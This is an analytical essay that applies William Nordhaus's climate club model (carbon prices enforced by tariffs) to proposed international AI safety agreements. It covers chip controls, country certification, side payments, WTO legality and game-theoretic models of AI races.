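# Nordhaus's climate club as a model for international AI safety agreements

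## The climate club model and what simulations of it show

A climate club is a coalition of countries that put a minimum price on their carbon emissions and levy a tariff on imports from countries that do not. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, set out the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015), his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He wanted to explain why voluntary climate treaties such as the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had achieved so little, and what might work better. Writers on AI governance have since proposed similar coalitions ("AI clubs" for short), in which the entry condition is a set of safety rules for advanced AI instead of a carbon price. Judging whether trade penalties could hold together an agreement on AI safety, as Nordhaus says they could for climate, first requires understanding how the penalties work in his model and how much he had to assume to make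 them work.

### Why countries hold back

According to Nordhaus, the problem with climate treaties is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. Free-riding is a risk with any public good, because a public good reaches everybody whether or not they contributed. A stable climate is a global public good, since a tonne of carbon dioxide that France does not emit slows warming in Brazil too. A club good also serves many people at once, but its owners can exclude outsiders. Golf courses and low-tariff access to other countries' markets are both club goods. Nordhaus proposes tying market access to climate action, so that a country that free-rides on the climate loses something else it values.

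Restraint in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may have the same structure. Suppose a state makes its developers run expensive safety tests, or caps the computing power they may use for training. Its own firms lose time and sales, and its armed forces may lose an advantage. If the rules lower the chance of a disaster that would cross borders, every other state shares in the benefit, so each state would prefer that the others hold back. After an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, a philosopher of technology argued in Gizmodo that AI research exemplifies the free-rider problem and that no mechanism existed to enforce a pause. It is less settled how well the economic concept of a public good fits AI safety. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether and how the concept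 helps with advanced AI, and they look for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Of those fields, climate is the one for which economists have simulated clubs in detail.

### The 2015 model

In Nordhaus's simplest version, a country's welfare equals its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the damage it suffers from climate change. The cost of cutting rises with the square of the share of emissions cut. Damage rises in proportion to world emissions, and each country suffers in proportion to its share of world output. Call that share θ, and call the damage that one more tonne does to the whole world γ, the global social cost of carbon. A country that looks only to its own interest keeps cutting until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the harm that tonne would do at home. Its carbon price is therefore

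τ = θγ.

With a global social cost of $25 a tonne, a country that produces a tenth of world output and acts alone sets a carbon price of $2.50. The world average price, weighted by country size, is the global social cost times the sum of the squared output shares, which economists call the Herfindahl index. The index would be 10% for ten equal countries and is about 12% for the actual distribution of national output. So if every country acts alone, the average carbon price is roughly 12% of the efficient level. Nordhaus's more detailed RICE-2010 model, with 12 regions and many periods, gives 11%.

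Two countries can improve on this by agreeing on a carbon price equal to the sum of their separate damages, and neither gains by pulling out. Coalitions stay small because each new member pushes the agreed price further above what any member would choose alone, which increases the saving from quitting. A country that quits still benefits from most of the abatement, since the remaining members lower their price only somewhat. A coalition is stable if no country or group of countries would gain by leaving or joining it. With identical countries, Nordhaus finds stable coalitions of only two or three members. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Dutta and Mateen (2025) also find a maximum of three members when countries make no side payments.

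If members can use only climate policy to punish a country that quits, they have to emit more themselves, which harms them along with everyone else. Nordhaus likens such punishments to a doomsday device, and they are least credible against a small country whose emissions hardly matter. He concludes that the penalty must be external, meaning that members draw it from another relationship with the country. In his example, members of a whale-protection treaty put import duties on related products from an uncooperative country. The duties are unrelated to the number of whales, so members can impose them without killing whales themselves.

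Tariffs can also benefit the country that imposes them, whereas most sanctions hurt the sender. When Europe restricts purchases from Russian energy companies, for example, Europeans are likely to pay more for energy. But if a country or bloc buys a large share of what others sell, a small tax on imports can push down the price that foreign sellers accept, so that foreigners bear part of the tax. While the tariff is low, this gain exceeds what the importing country loses from reduced trade. Trade theory calls the rate at which the net gain peaks the "optimal tariff". Below that rate, a club member profits from carrying out its tariff threat, provided that nobody retaliates.

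Nordhaus takes four conditions for a successful club from the theory of clubs. There must be a resource similar to a public good that members can share. Each member must be better off in the club, even after paying dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. The membership must be stable, so that nobody wants to leave. Nordhaus proposes tariffs as the low-cost penalty and uses simulations to test whether the club would be stable.

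Nordhaus's club would set a single carbon price, perhaps $25 a tonne, which each member could reach through a tax, a market in emission permits or both. Negotiators would have to agree on only one number, whereas the Kyoto Protocol set a separate emissions target for each country. The club would charge a flat percentage tariff on everything it imports from non-members, rather than a duty on the carbon in each product. Coal-fired electricity in the United States, for example, is a major source of emissions, but the country exports less than 1% of the power it generates, so a carbon duty would have little effect on it. Flat tariffs would conflict with existing trade law, which Nordhaus proposes to amend.

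### The American example

Nordhaus illustrates the incentives with the choice the United States would face if the other high-income countries had already joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
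| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

With no tariff, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year, because it would spend $11.6 billion more on abatement and avoid $3.4 billion of damage. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion by joining.

Most of that reversal comes from what the United States gains by imposing tariffs on the countries still outside the club, rather than from the penalty it avoids. Tariffs shift the American calculation by $52.3 billion, of which $36.7 billion is this gain and $15.6 billion is the harm avoided. As more countries join, the gain shrinks because fewer are left to tax, while the harm of being outside grows. In a separate calculation for a 2% tariff, Nordhaus finds that the United States would lose $10 billion a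 year as the only country outside, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save on climate policy.

### Forty-four regimes

Nordhaus built C-DICE, a model of 15 regions that uses 2011 data on output, emissions and trade, to test whether a club would be stable. He combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne) with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%, which makes 44 regimes. In each regime the target price equals the global social cost of carbon, so a club that every region joins delivers the efficient amount of abatement. The 15 regions can form 32,768 different clubs, which an algorithm searches for a stable one. It starts from one club, picks a random group of regions and reverses each one's membership. If every region in the group gains, it keeps the change. It repeats this until no such change can overturn the club, or until it starts to cycle through the same clubs.

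Without a tariff, no region joins the club at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the search from the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, again with no tariff, and every run collapsed to the level of abatement that countries choose alone. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or 3% are enough for full participation and all of the possible gains. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the gains, but with a tariff of 2% the club cycles among small memberships that average about three regions. The most successful $50 clubs are worth $312 billion a year to the world, compared with $63 billion when countries act alone.

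The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 per ton, because some countries stay out even when the tariff is 10%, the top of the range. At lower tariffs the world does no better than it would with a $50 target, and at middling tariffs it does worse because so few countries join.

This failure occurs because the cost of complying rises with the target price, while the penalty for refusing does not. A large country whose own damages are a tenth of the world's must raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 when the target is $25, and from $10 to $100 when the target is $100. Nordhaus's equations imply that a country's net loss from joining, before any tariffs, grows with the square of the target price, so quadrupling the price multiplies the loss by 16. In the American example, the loss would rise from $8.2 billion a year to about $131 billion, far more than the $52.3 billion incentive to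 join that a 4% tariff created. Each defection then encourages others, because it shrinks the club's market and makes exclusion from it a milder punishment.

Even a complete club at $50 would cut emissions by only 36%, against 72% at $100. Nordhaus wrote that deeper cuts would need better technology. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) extends the analysis from one period to many and finds that trade sanctions and rapid technological change can together reach the ambitious goals of international climate policy, but that neither is enough alone. Without rapid technological change, deep cuts cost too much for sanctions to induce them, and without sanctions, countries still free-ride. A club can therefore enforce a moderately expensive obligation, but something else has to keep the cost down.

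### When outsiders retaliate

The 2015 results depend on Nordhaus's assumption that the treaty would prohibit outsiders from retaliating against the tariff. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, drop this assumption. They use 2014 data for 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, and let outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that benefit them most. Core members, the countries that start the club and set its terms, move first, and the rest then decide whether to join. Club members also impose heavier penalties than in Nordhaus's simulations. They choose the trade taxes that benefit themselves most, and the median rate of these taxes on non-energy goods is about 17%.

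Farrokhi and Lashkaripour then look for the highest carbon price at which every country joins. The world's best possible policy, with carbon priced everywhere at a social cost of $156, would cut emissions by 41%. What a club can achieve depends heavily on who starts it:

| Core members | Highest carbon price with all countries in | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
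| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The order in which countries join depends on trade. When the EU and the United States form the core, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey immediately find it worthwhile to join. China joins only after most others have, once the club's combined market is large enough to matter to it. India and Australia join last.

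Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use the same model to test the main rival idea, carbon border taxes, which charge imports for the carbon emitted in making them and do not reward a foreign government for changing its policy. If every country set the carbon tax that suited itself, world emissions would fall by 5.4%. Border taxes would cut them by a further 1.3%, compared with 37.6% under efficient carbon prices, so they achieve only 3.4% of the possible reduction. Border taxes achieve so little for three reasons. A border tax based on an industry's national average gives no single firm a reason to become cleaner. More than 80% of emissions from production come from industries that trade little. And when border taxes reduce demand for fuel, its price falls, and countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia burn more of it. The contrast with the climate club is good evidence for Nordhaus's central claim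 in 2015, that tariffs are more effective as a threat to governments than as a tax on goods.

The 68% figure calls for caution. Universal membership is partly a result of the method, since Farrokhi and Lashkaripour choose the price to secure it. More important, they assume that the core members obey the club's rules. They check that each core member ends up better off than it is today, but not whether it would do better still by leaving. For the strongest club, they therefore assume that the EU, the United States and China have already agreed among themselves and will keep their word.

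*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) uses an updated version of Nordhaus's model to show how much a club's effect depends on outsiders joining. If the EU and the United States form an ordinary club that nobody else joins, world abatement rises from 7% to 9% of the efficient level. Iverson's alternative exempts outsiders from the tariff if they price carbon at a set fraction of the club's own average. The club sets this fraction as high as it can without provoking a trade war, which is 43% in the model, and abatement reaches 32% of the efficient level. A small group with limited trading power may therefore achieve more abatement by demanding less of outsiders.

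### How large a tariff?

The penalties of 2% to 5% that were enough in Nordhaus's model look low beside later estimates. *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) models a planner who chooses the carbon tax, the tariff and the membership together to maximize world welfare. In the March 2025 version, the best club has a carbon tax of about $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on outsiders. The club leaves out several fossil-fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. Emissions fall by 38%, and the world gets about nine-tenths of the welfare gain it would get if nobody could free-ride.

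The club leaves some countries outside because a tariff can do only limited harm. Bourany calculates what each country would lose if all the others put a 500% tariff on its goods, which is close to cutting off its exports altogether. China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of South-East Asia and Europe would lose more than 5% of their consumption. Russia and the Middle East would lose less because they trade less in ordinary goods, and they would also lose the most from a high carbon tax, close to 4% of consumption. Beyond a certain point, raising the tariff puts no more pressure on them. Tariffs on their oil and gas do, and with those available Bourany's club can include every country at the globally optimal tax.

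In his model, retaliation makes leaving the club more attractive when the carbon tax is high and the tariff is moderate. But a club that is already large may bring everyone in by threatening an all-out trade war, which outsiders fear more than members do.

Bourany's numbers have changed a good deal between versions. The November 2024 draft, Bourany (2024), had a $100 carbon tax, a 50% tariff and only Russia outside the club. By December 2025, in the abstract for Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* (2025), the tax was $120, the tariff was 90%, and Russia, the Gulf countries and Nigeria were outside. The carbon tax and Russia's absence have held up fairly well across the versions, but the tariff has changed too much for either 50% or 90% to be treated as a measurement.

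### What the models leave out

All of these economists treat a government as a single actor that pursues national economic welfare, or something close to it. Nordhaus explicitly sets aside partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour, and assumes that countries ratify and carry out whatever they negotiate. He also assumes that each additional tonne of carbon does the same damage, which excludes catastrophic thresholds. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour describe their results as the limit of what policy could achieve, and do not claim to explain how governments behave.

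The gap matters most for the tariff threat. If every country joins the club, nobody pays the tariff, so the outcome depends on countries believing that members would impose it. The simulations assume this belief and cannot test it. In Nordhaus's model, the threat is easy to carry out because members gain from imposing the tariff. But if the target can retaliate, exporters in member countries stand to lose, and the models leave out their votes and lobbying. A government might reasonably decide that punishing a large trading partner is not worth the trouble, and a partner that expects this has no reason to join.

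Nordhaus offered his figures as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He also warned that his proposal would put at risk an open trading system that had taken decades to negotiate, and said countries should accept the link between climate and trade only if the benefits were clear and worth the risk.

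## Designs for AI agreements that penalise outsiders

Few writers on AI governance appear to discuss Nordhaus's climate club by name, but five proposals in the field are similar enough in structure to compare with it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries with adequate AI regulation. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) propose reserving the most advanced AI chips for countries that regulate frontier AI. Belfield calls his version a Secure Chips Agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence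 Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and deny chips to countries that refuse to sign. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests that democracies adopt border measures against AI services without a safety certificate.

None of these writers cites Nordhaus when setting out the penalties. Trager and colleagues use the international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering as models. O'Keefe, Belfield, and Scher and colleagues draw mainly on nuclear agreements. Catalini and colleagues start from an economic model in which companies deploy AI faster than people can check its work.

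| Proposal | Entry condition | Penalty on outsiders | Benefit of membership | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Licensing of frontier models, AI firms and large data centres | Ban on imports made with their AI; possibly no chips | Free trade in AI goods; help with regulation | An international body checks countries; national regulators check firms |
| O'Keefe | Safety rules, benefit sharing and joint export controls | No frontier chips or AI models | Chips, plus aid for poorer members | Inspectors, other members and leading states' intelligence services |
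| Belfield | Regulation that meets an international agency's safeguards | No large purchases of the most advanced chips | The right to import them | The agency |
| Scher and colleagues | No large training runs; limits on research; monitored chips | No chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions or stronger action | The right to own and make AI chips under supervision | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
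| Catalini and colleagues | Verifiable safety standards, left undefined | Border measures against uncertified AI services | Access to the coalition's markets | Cryptographic records |

### Certifying whole countries

Under the plan of Trager and colleagues, each country would need to license the training of very large models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They suggest 10²⁴ calculations as a possible threshold for a very large model. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms. The international body would check whether each country had adopted these rules and was able to enforce them. National regulators would inspect the companies, because countries with leading AI firms would otherwise fear that foreign inspectors might pass on trade secrets. Smaller countries could ask the international body to monitor their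 firms. The plan does not cover military AI.

Aviation and shipping already have similar arrangements, in which an international body sets the standards and individual states impose the penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight but does not punish them. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of the organisation's standards. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from countries that fail to meet international rules.

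Trager and colleagues add a rule to make states carry out that penalty. Members could otherwise free-ride on one another's enforcement, because a country that punishes another usually loses some trade. Under the added rule, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws banned AI trade with uncertified countries. Suppose that Brazil lost its certificate. Germany would normally weigh its lost trade with Brazil against the small amount of pressure it could add by joining a ban. Under this rule, it would weigh that lost trade against losing access to every other member's market. Members that wanted to spare Brazil would have to act together to change the rules, so the difficulty of collective action would favour enforcement.

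This explains better than the climate simulations do why members would carry out their threats, but the explanation is incomplete. The other members must be willing to withdraw Germany's certificate, which would harm them more than punishing Brazil would. The threat is therefore more convincing against small and medium-sized members than against the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, a series of others could follow. They also expect that states would need more political will to start an agreement with this rule than one without it.

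A 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues offers some support for trade penalties in general. It found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims, but this may be partly because states accept strict enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply.

Trager and colleagues want their organisation to grow beyond a small club, though they suggest starting with one if necessary. They say that like-minded countries could start sooner and would trust one another with more information, but that other states would see their standards as less legitimate and be less inclined to follow them. A small group might also help wider negotiations, because its members could fall back on it if the talks failed.

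A more practical problem is detecting whether a product was made with uncertified AI. Customs officers can see which country an aircraft comes from, but a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. Catalini and colleagues propose that AI services carry cryptographic records of which version of a model ran and what it did. Buyers abroad could then check the records instead of relying on a government's assurances. The records could show that a certified model did the work, but somebody would still have to establish that the model was safe, and an exporter could hide its use of AI. The proposal takes up only three paragraphs of a paper more than 100 pages long, and it does not specify the safety standard or who would set it.

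### Making chips the prize

O'Keefe and Belfield rely on control of supply rather than demand. In 2024, according to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print them. A few core members could therefore deny chips to everyone else, whereas a tariff club needs a much larger share of world trade before exclusion hurts outsiders.

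Belfield adds that countries cannot escape the penalty by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. A country that joined and then broke the rules would fall behind within a few years. He would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary electronics would be unaffected.

Denying a country advanced chips also differs from Nordhaus's tariff because it makes a dangerous model harder to train even if the country's government never gives in. A tariff on the country's furniture would not reduce its emissions unless the government gave in. Members therefore have a reason to withhold chips even if they do not expect the government to change its mind, although their chipmakers lose sales. However, the penalty weakens as the target finds substitutes. Belfield accepts that his agreement would encourage smuggling,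 domestic chip industries and methods of training AI with less computing power, but argues that existing export controls already do so.

Catalini and colleagues are less confident in chip controls. They prefer to restrict access to markets because they expect better algorithms to keep lowering the computing power that a dangerous model needs, and because anyone can already download many capable models. The choice between the two penalties depends partly on whether controlling chips or tracing services becomes harder first.

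It also matters whether an excluded country can end its exclusion by complying, as it could in Nordhaus's club. The American controls on advanced chips that began in 2022 were meant to hold China back, and they did not offer China a way to regain access by adopting safety rules. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least create such a route, though he thinks the supervising agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. O'Keefe leaves open whether countries that are not democracies could join. A club that excluded China even if China complied might slow Chinese AI development, but it would give the Chinese government no reason to adopt the club's rules.

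Scher and colleagues instead put China at the centre of their draft treaty. China and the United States would form the first executive council, each with a veto. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the figure at which Trager and colleagues suggest licensing might begin. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many to train. Runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which might soon bring a banned model under the limit.

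This obligation is far more expensive than safety testing, and in Nordhaus's simulations even a 10% tariff failed to hold a club together once the obligation became expensive enough. Scher and colleagues propose penalties beyond the loss of chips. If a country outside the treaty worked towards superintelligence, members could impose economic sanctions and then take steps to disrupt the project. At that point the arrangement is more like arms control enforcement than a climate club.

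### Should members pay others to join?

Most of the AI proposals offer outsiders some help as well as a penalty. O'Keefe's goes furthest, requiring the countries that stand to gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. Recipients might choose subsidised access to AI models, reserved computing capacity, help building their own expertise, or cash. O'Keefe sees this partly as compensation for the cost of regulation.

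Nordhaus excluded such side payments from his club because he thought they would make it unstable. However the members divided their gains, somebody could offer a few of them a better deal. As an invented example, suppose three countries would gain a total of $90 billion a year by cooperating, and any two would gain a total of $80 billion without the third. If all three share equally, each receives $30 billion, so two of them can do better by leaving and taking $40 billion each. The excluded country can then offer one of the pair $45 billion and keep $35 billion for itself.

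No division of the $90 billion would last, because the two countries with the smallest shares get at most $60 billion between them and could get $80 billion by leaving together. A lasting division is possible only if two countries on their own can secure no more than two-thirds of what all three would gain.

An AI club could well face competing offers, and O'Keefe notes that China might offer technological aid with fewer conditions than his agreement. But Nordhaus's objection applies to payments between members, not to benefits such as market access, on which his own club depends. Permission to buy chips is closer to market access than to cash, so the objection counts more against O'Keefe's aid programmes than against Belfield's import rights.

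Simulations suggest that a small climate club will attract more countries if it offers members larger trade benefits. Members can also promise to cut emissions further if another country joins. In the simulations, these conditional commitments achieved little alone but attracted more countries when combined with trade benefits. Members of an AI club might similarly promise to accept a lower limit on training if a rival accepted it too.

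Direct payments also work in *Side-payments*, a simulation study of climate clubs. By paying other countries to join, one or two large emitters can start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of world emissions, if the global benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. The payments total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This is evidence that payments can attract members, but it answers Nordhaus only if no rival coalition is bidding for the same countries.

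AI adds the difficulty that a country might take the benefits and leave. O'Keefe warns that sharing chips or model weights, the files that contain a trained model, could undermine the agreement for this reason. Members can cut off a country's access to a model that runs in their own data centres, but they cannot take back a copied file. Chips are an intermediate case, because a country that leaves can keep using the ones it has until they become outdated.

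Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chipmaking equipment, because a country might join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. Their draft therefore lets members sell one another chips by default, but requires the whole executive council to approve each transfer of equipment.

### Would the penalties be lawful?

Mavroidis and Tarr argued in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) that Nordhaus's plan to amend World Trade Organization (WTO) rules to allow his flat tariff is impractical. The two amendments that WTO members have passed took about 20 years to become law. The one on trade in goods let developing countries opt out if they lacked the capacity to comply, but a climate club would not work if it exempted China and India.

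Mavroidis and Tarr instead designed a club to fit the existing rules. Members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, using any lawful policies. They would put high and rising tariffs on carbon-intensive goods from outsiders, and a surcharge of up to 10% on all goods from outsiders except an agreed list of green products. Members that missed their interim targets would face tariffs too. Unlike Nordhaus's club, this one would include payments to developing members with low emissions per person, from a voluntary fund.

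Mavroidis and Tarr base their legal case on exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. One exception lets countries restrict trade to conserve exhaustible natural resources if they also act at home. In a dispute over Indonesian palm oil, a WTO panel accepted that measures to limit greenhouse gases can qualify. Earlier rulings required that any discrimination have a reasonable connection to the goal, and that importers accept goods from countries that reach the same goal by different means. Mavroidis and Tarr believe that a panel would uphold their club but admit that it raises unsettled questions. The surcharge seems hardest to defend, because a tariff on furniture affects emissions only by putting pressure on another government.

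An AI club could not easily use the WTO exception for natural resources. In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues instead rely on the exceptions for measures that protect life and health or a country's essential security. They also point out that the WTO agreement on technical standards favours rules based on international standards, which their proposed certifying body could supply.

Restrictions might still have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would consider how important the goal was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the danger from AI would easily make the goal important enough, but that much of the rest would depend on the details of the ban. They also note that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI at all, and that the exceptions usually concern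 a finished product, whereas this ban would depend on where and how the AI behind it was trained.

In general, the easier a penalty is to defend in court, the less it resembles Nordhaus's. A country can plausibly say that it bans an uncertified AI service to protect its own citizens. It would struggle to say the same of a tariff on an uncertified country's steel, though the tariff might put more pressure on that country's government. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues could become more like the steel tariff as companies use AI in more of their work. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would then cover more of world trade, making it a stronger threat but harder to justify as necessary.

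### Would states sign?

A written design can show how the parts of an agreement would fit together, but not whether governments would accept it. Trager and colleagues, for example, explain how certificates could keep members enforcing a ban. Nordhaus at least estimated what each region would gain or lose by joining his club, but none of the five AI proposals offers comparable figures. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and O'Keefe says that nobody knows whether members could monitor and enforce his proposed agreement at a cost they would accept.

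## Whether advanced AI meets the model's conditions

A country that free-rides on climate policy saves money. A state that keeps building AI while others hold back may save money too, but it may also gain power over them. Nordhaus's equations have no term for that gain, so applying them to AI means adding one. A state has reason to join an AI club if

penalty ≥ cost of compliance − own safety gain + advantage from racing.

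The penalty is what a state loses by staying outside. Compliance costs include safety tests and lost sales. A state's own safety gain is the harm it avoids by being careful. The advantage from racing is the economic or military lead it gives up by joining. Without the advantage from racing, the condition matches Nordhaus's American example, in which any trade incentive worth more than $8.2 billion a year would persuade the United States to join.

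A hypothetical example shows how much the extra term matters. Suppose complying costs a state 30 and brings it a safety gain of 10, and the penalty is 50 multiplied by the coalition's share of the relevant market, such as that for advanced chips.

| Advantage from racing | Penalty needed | Market share the coalition needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40% |
| 25 | 45 | 90% |
| 40 | 60 | No coalition is large enough |

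In an AI agreement, unlike in a climate club, the advantage from racing may also grow as more rivals stop, which would offset part of the growing penalty.

Safety work can affect the balance of power because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some of it makes AI more capable or requires very capable AI. States might therefore keep safety tools to themselves, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

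### Is racing in a state's interest?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country either develops it at a normal pace or accelerates by putting less effort into safety. The first to succeed receives a prize A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country at the normal pace has only a chance x, below 50%, against a rival that accelerates. Accelerating alone therefore brings a benefit of

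(0.5 − x)(A − B),

minus the cost c. If the benefit is larger than c, both countries accelerate, though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the countries face a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but accelerates if it expects the other to.

Abraham and colleagues do not include a trade penalty, but their formula implies how large one would have to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. Accelerating is then worth 12 before counting the danger. If c is 5, a penalty above 7 keeps a country at the normal pace if its rival does the same. If the rival is already accelerating, the danger exists whatever the country does, and only a penalty above 12 works. Raising c to 20 removes the need for a penalty in the first case but not the second, so fear of disaster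 can replace a penalty only between countries that expect each other to hold back.

Several writers argue that this fear should be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race would therefore risk war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. They concede that racing may make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions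 for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and compares the harm from a catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Its formulas give two thresholds for when evenly matched rivals would pause in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both countries race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to. When one country is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other races to overtake it.

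Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when an existing agreement between two blocs would last. In their example, winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement holds if the first bloc to break it would have less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56%.

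The modellers chose these payoffs, and nobody has measured what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues see growing concern in open letters, opinion polls and summits, but say the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Many countries have no prospect of building frontier AI, so they would probably gain almost nothing from racing, and Nordhaus's reasoning applies to them fairly well. It is least reliable for the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most to an AI club.

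### When one outsider could cause the disaster

In Nordhaus's model, every tonne of carbon does equal damage, so a club that covers most emissions secures most of the benefit. He warned that a catastrophic threshold could make coalitions unstable. If emissions above a certain level would cause unlimited damage, many different groups of countries could keep the world below that level. A club might then survive one country leaving, but not several countries entering and leaving.

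A single AI project might cause a disaster. How much this weakens a partial club depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose ten countries each run a project with an independent 5% chance of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 40%. If nine of the countries stop, it falls to 5%, so nine-tenths participation removes almost nine-tenths of the danger. But if each project has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, stopping nine of them only reduces the chance from almost 100% to 90%.

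In the second case, the first countries to stop gain almost no safety while the last gains a great deal, so the club is hard to start but easier to complete. If the safety gain in the earlier example were zero instead of 10, the coalition would need 60% of the market rather than 40%, even if racing brought no advantage.

MIRI accepts that one reckless project outside its proposed treaty could cancel out every member's caution. It also expects outsiders to attract researchers, host banned work and undercut members' companies. But it argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could slow these projects enough to detect and stop them. Members would also monitor their own data centres to stop outsiders from training models there remotely.

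This is a good answer for small countries with few chips. It does not solve the problem of the United States and China, because MIRI expects both to join early. Slowing outsiders also provides only temporary safety. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. It also warns that the task becomes harder the longer governments wait.

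### Who pays for the penalty?

Nordhaus's tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, but refusing to sell chips costs the seller money and sends customers to any rival supplier outside the club. If every important supplier belongs to the club, no major rival gains those customers, but the suppliers still lose sales and have a reason to lobby for exceptions.

In trade theory, a country that dominates the supply of a good can profit by taxing its exports, which makes foreign buyers pay more. But a tax on chip exports would slow outsiders less than a ban, because those that paid it would still get their chips. A club that wants chip controls to limit dangerous training therefore has to give up some revenue, and its members must value the added safety more than that revenue.

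Denying chips could also backfire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very lax ones let evasion continue, so the most effective controls fall in between.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues suggest that chip controls could also make a country they hold back more inclined to race, although less likely to win. In the winner-takes-all example above, a country level with its rival will join it in a pause if catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. For a country far behind, that threshold rises towards 4.2, because pausing means almost certain defeat.

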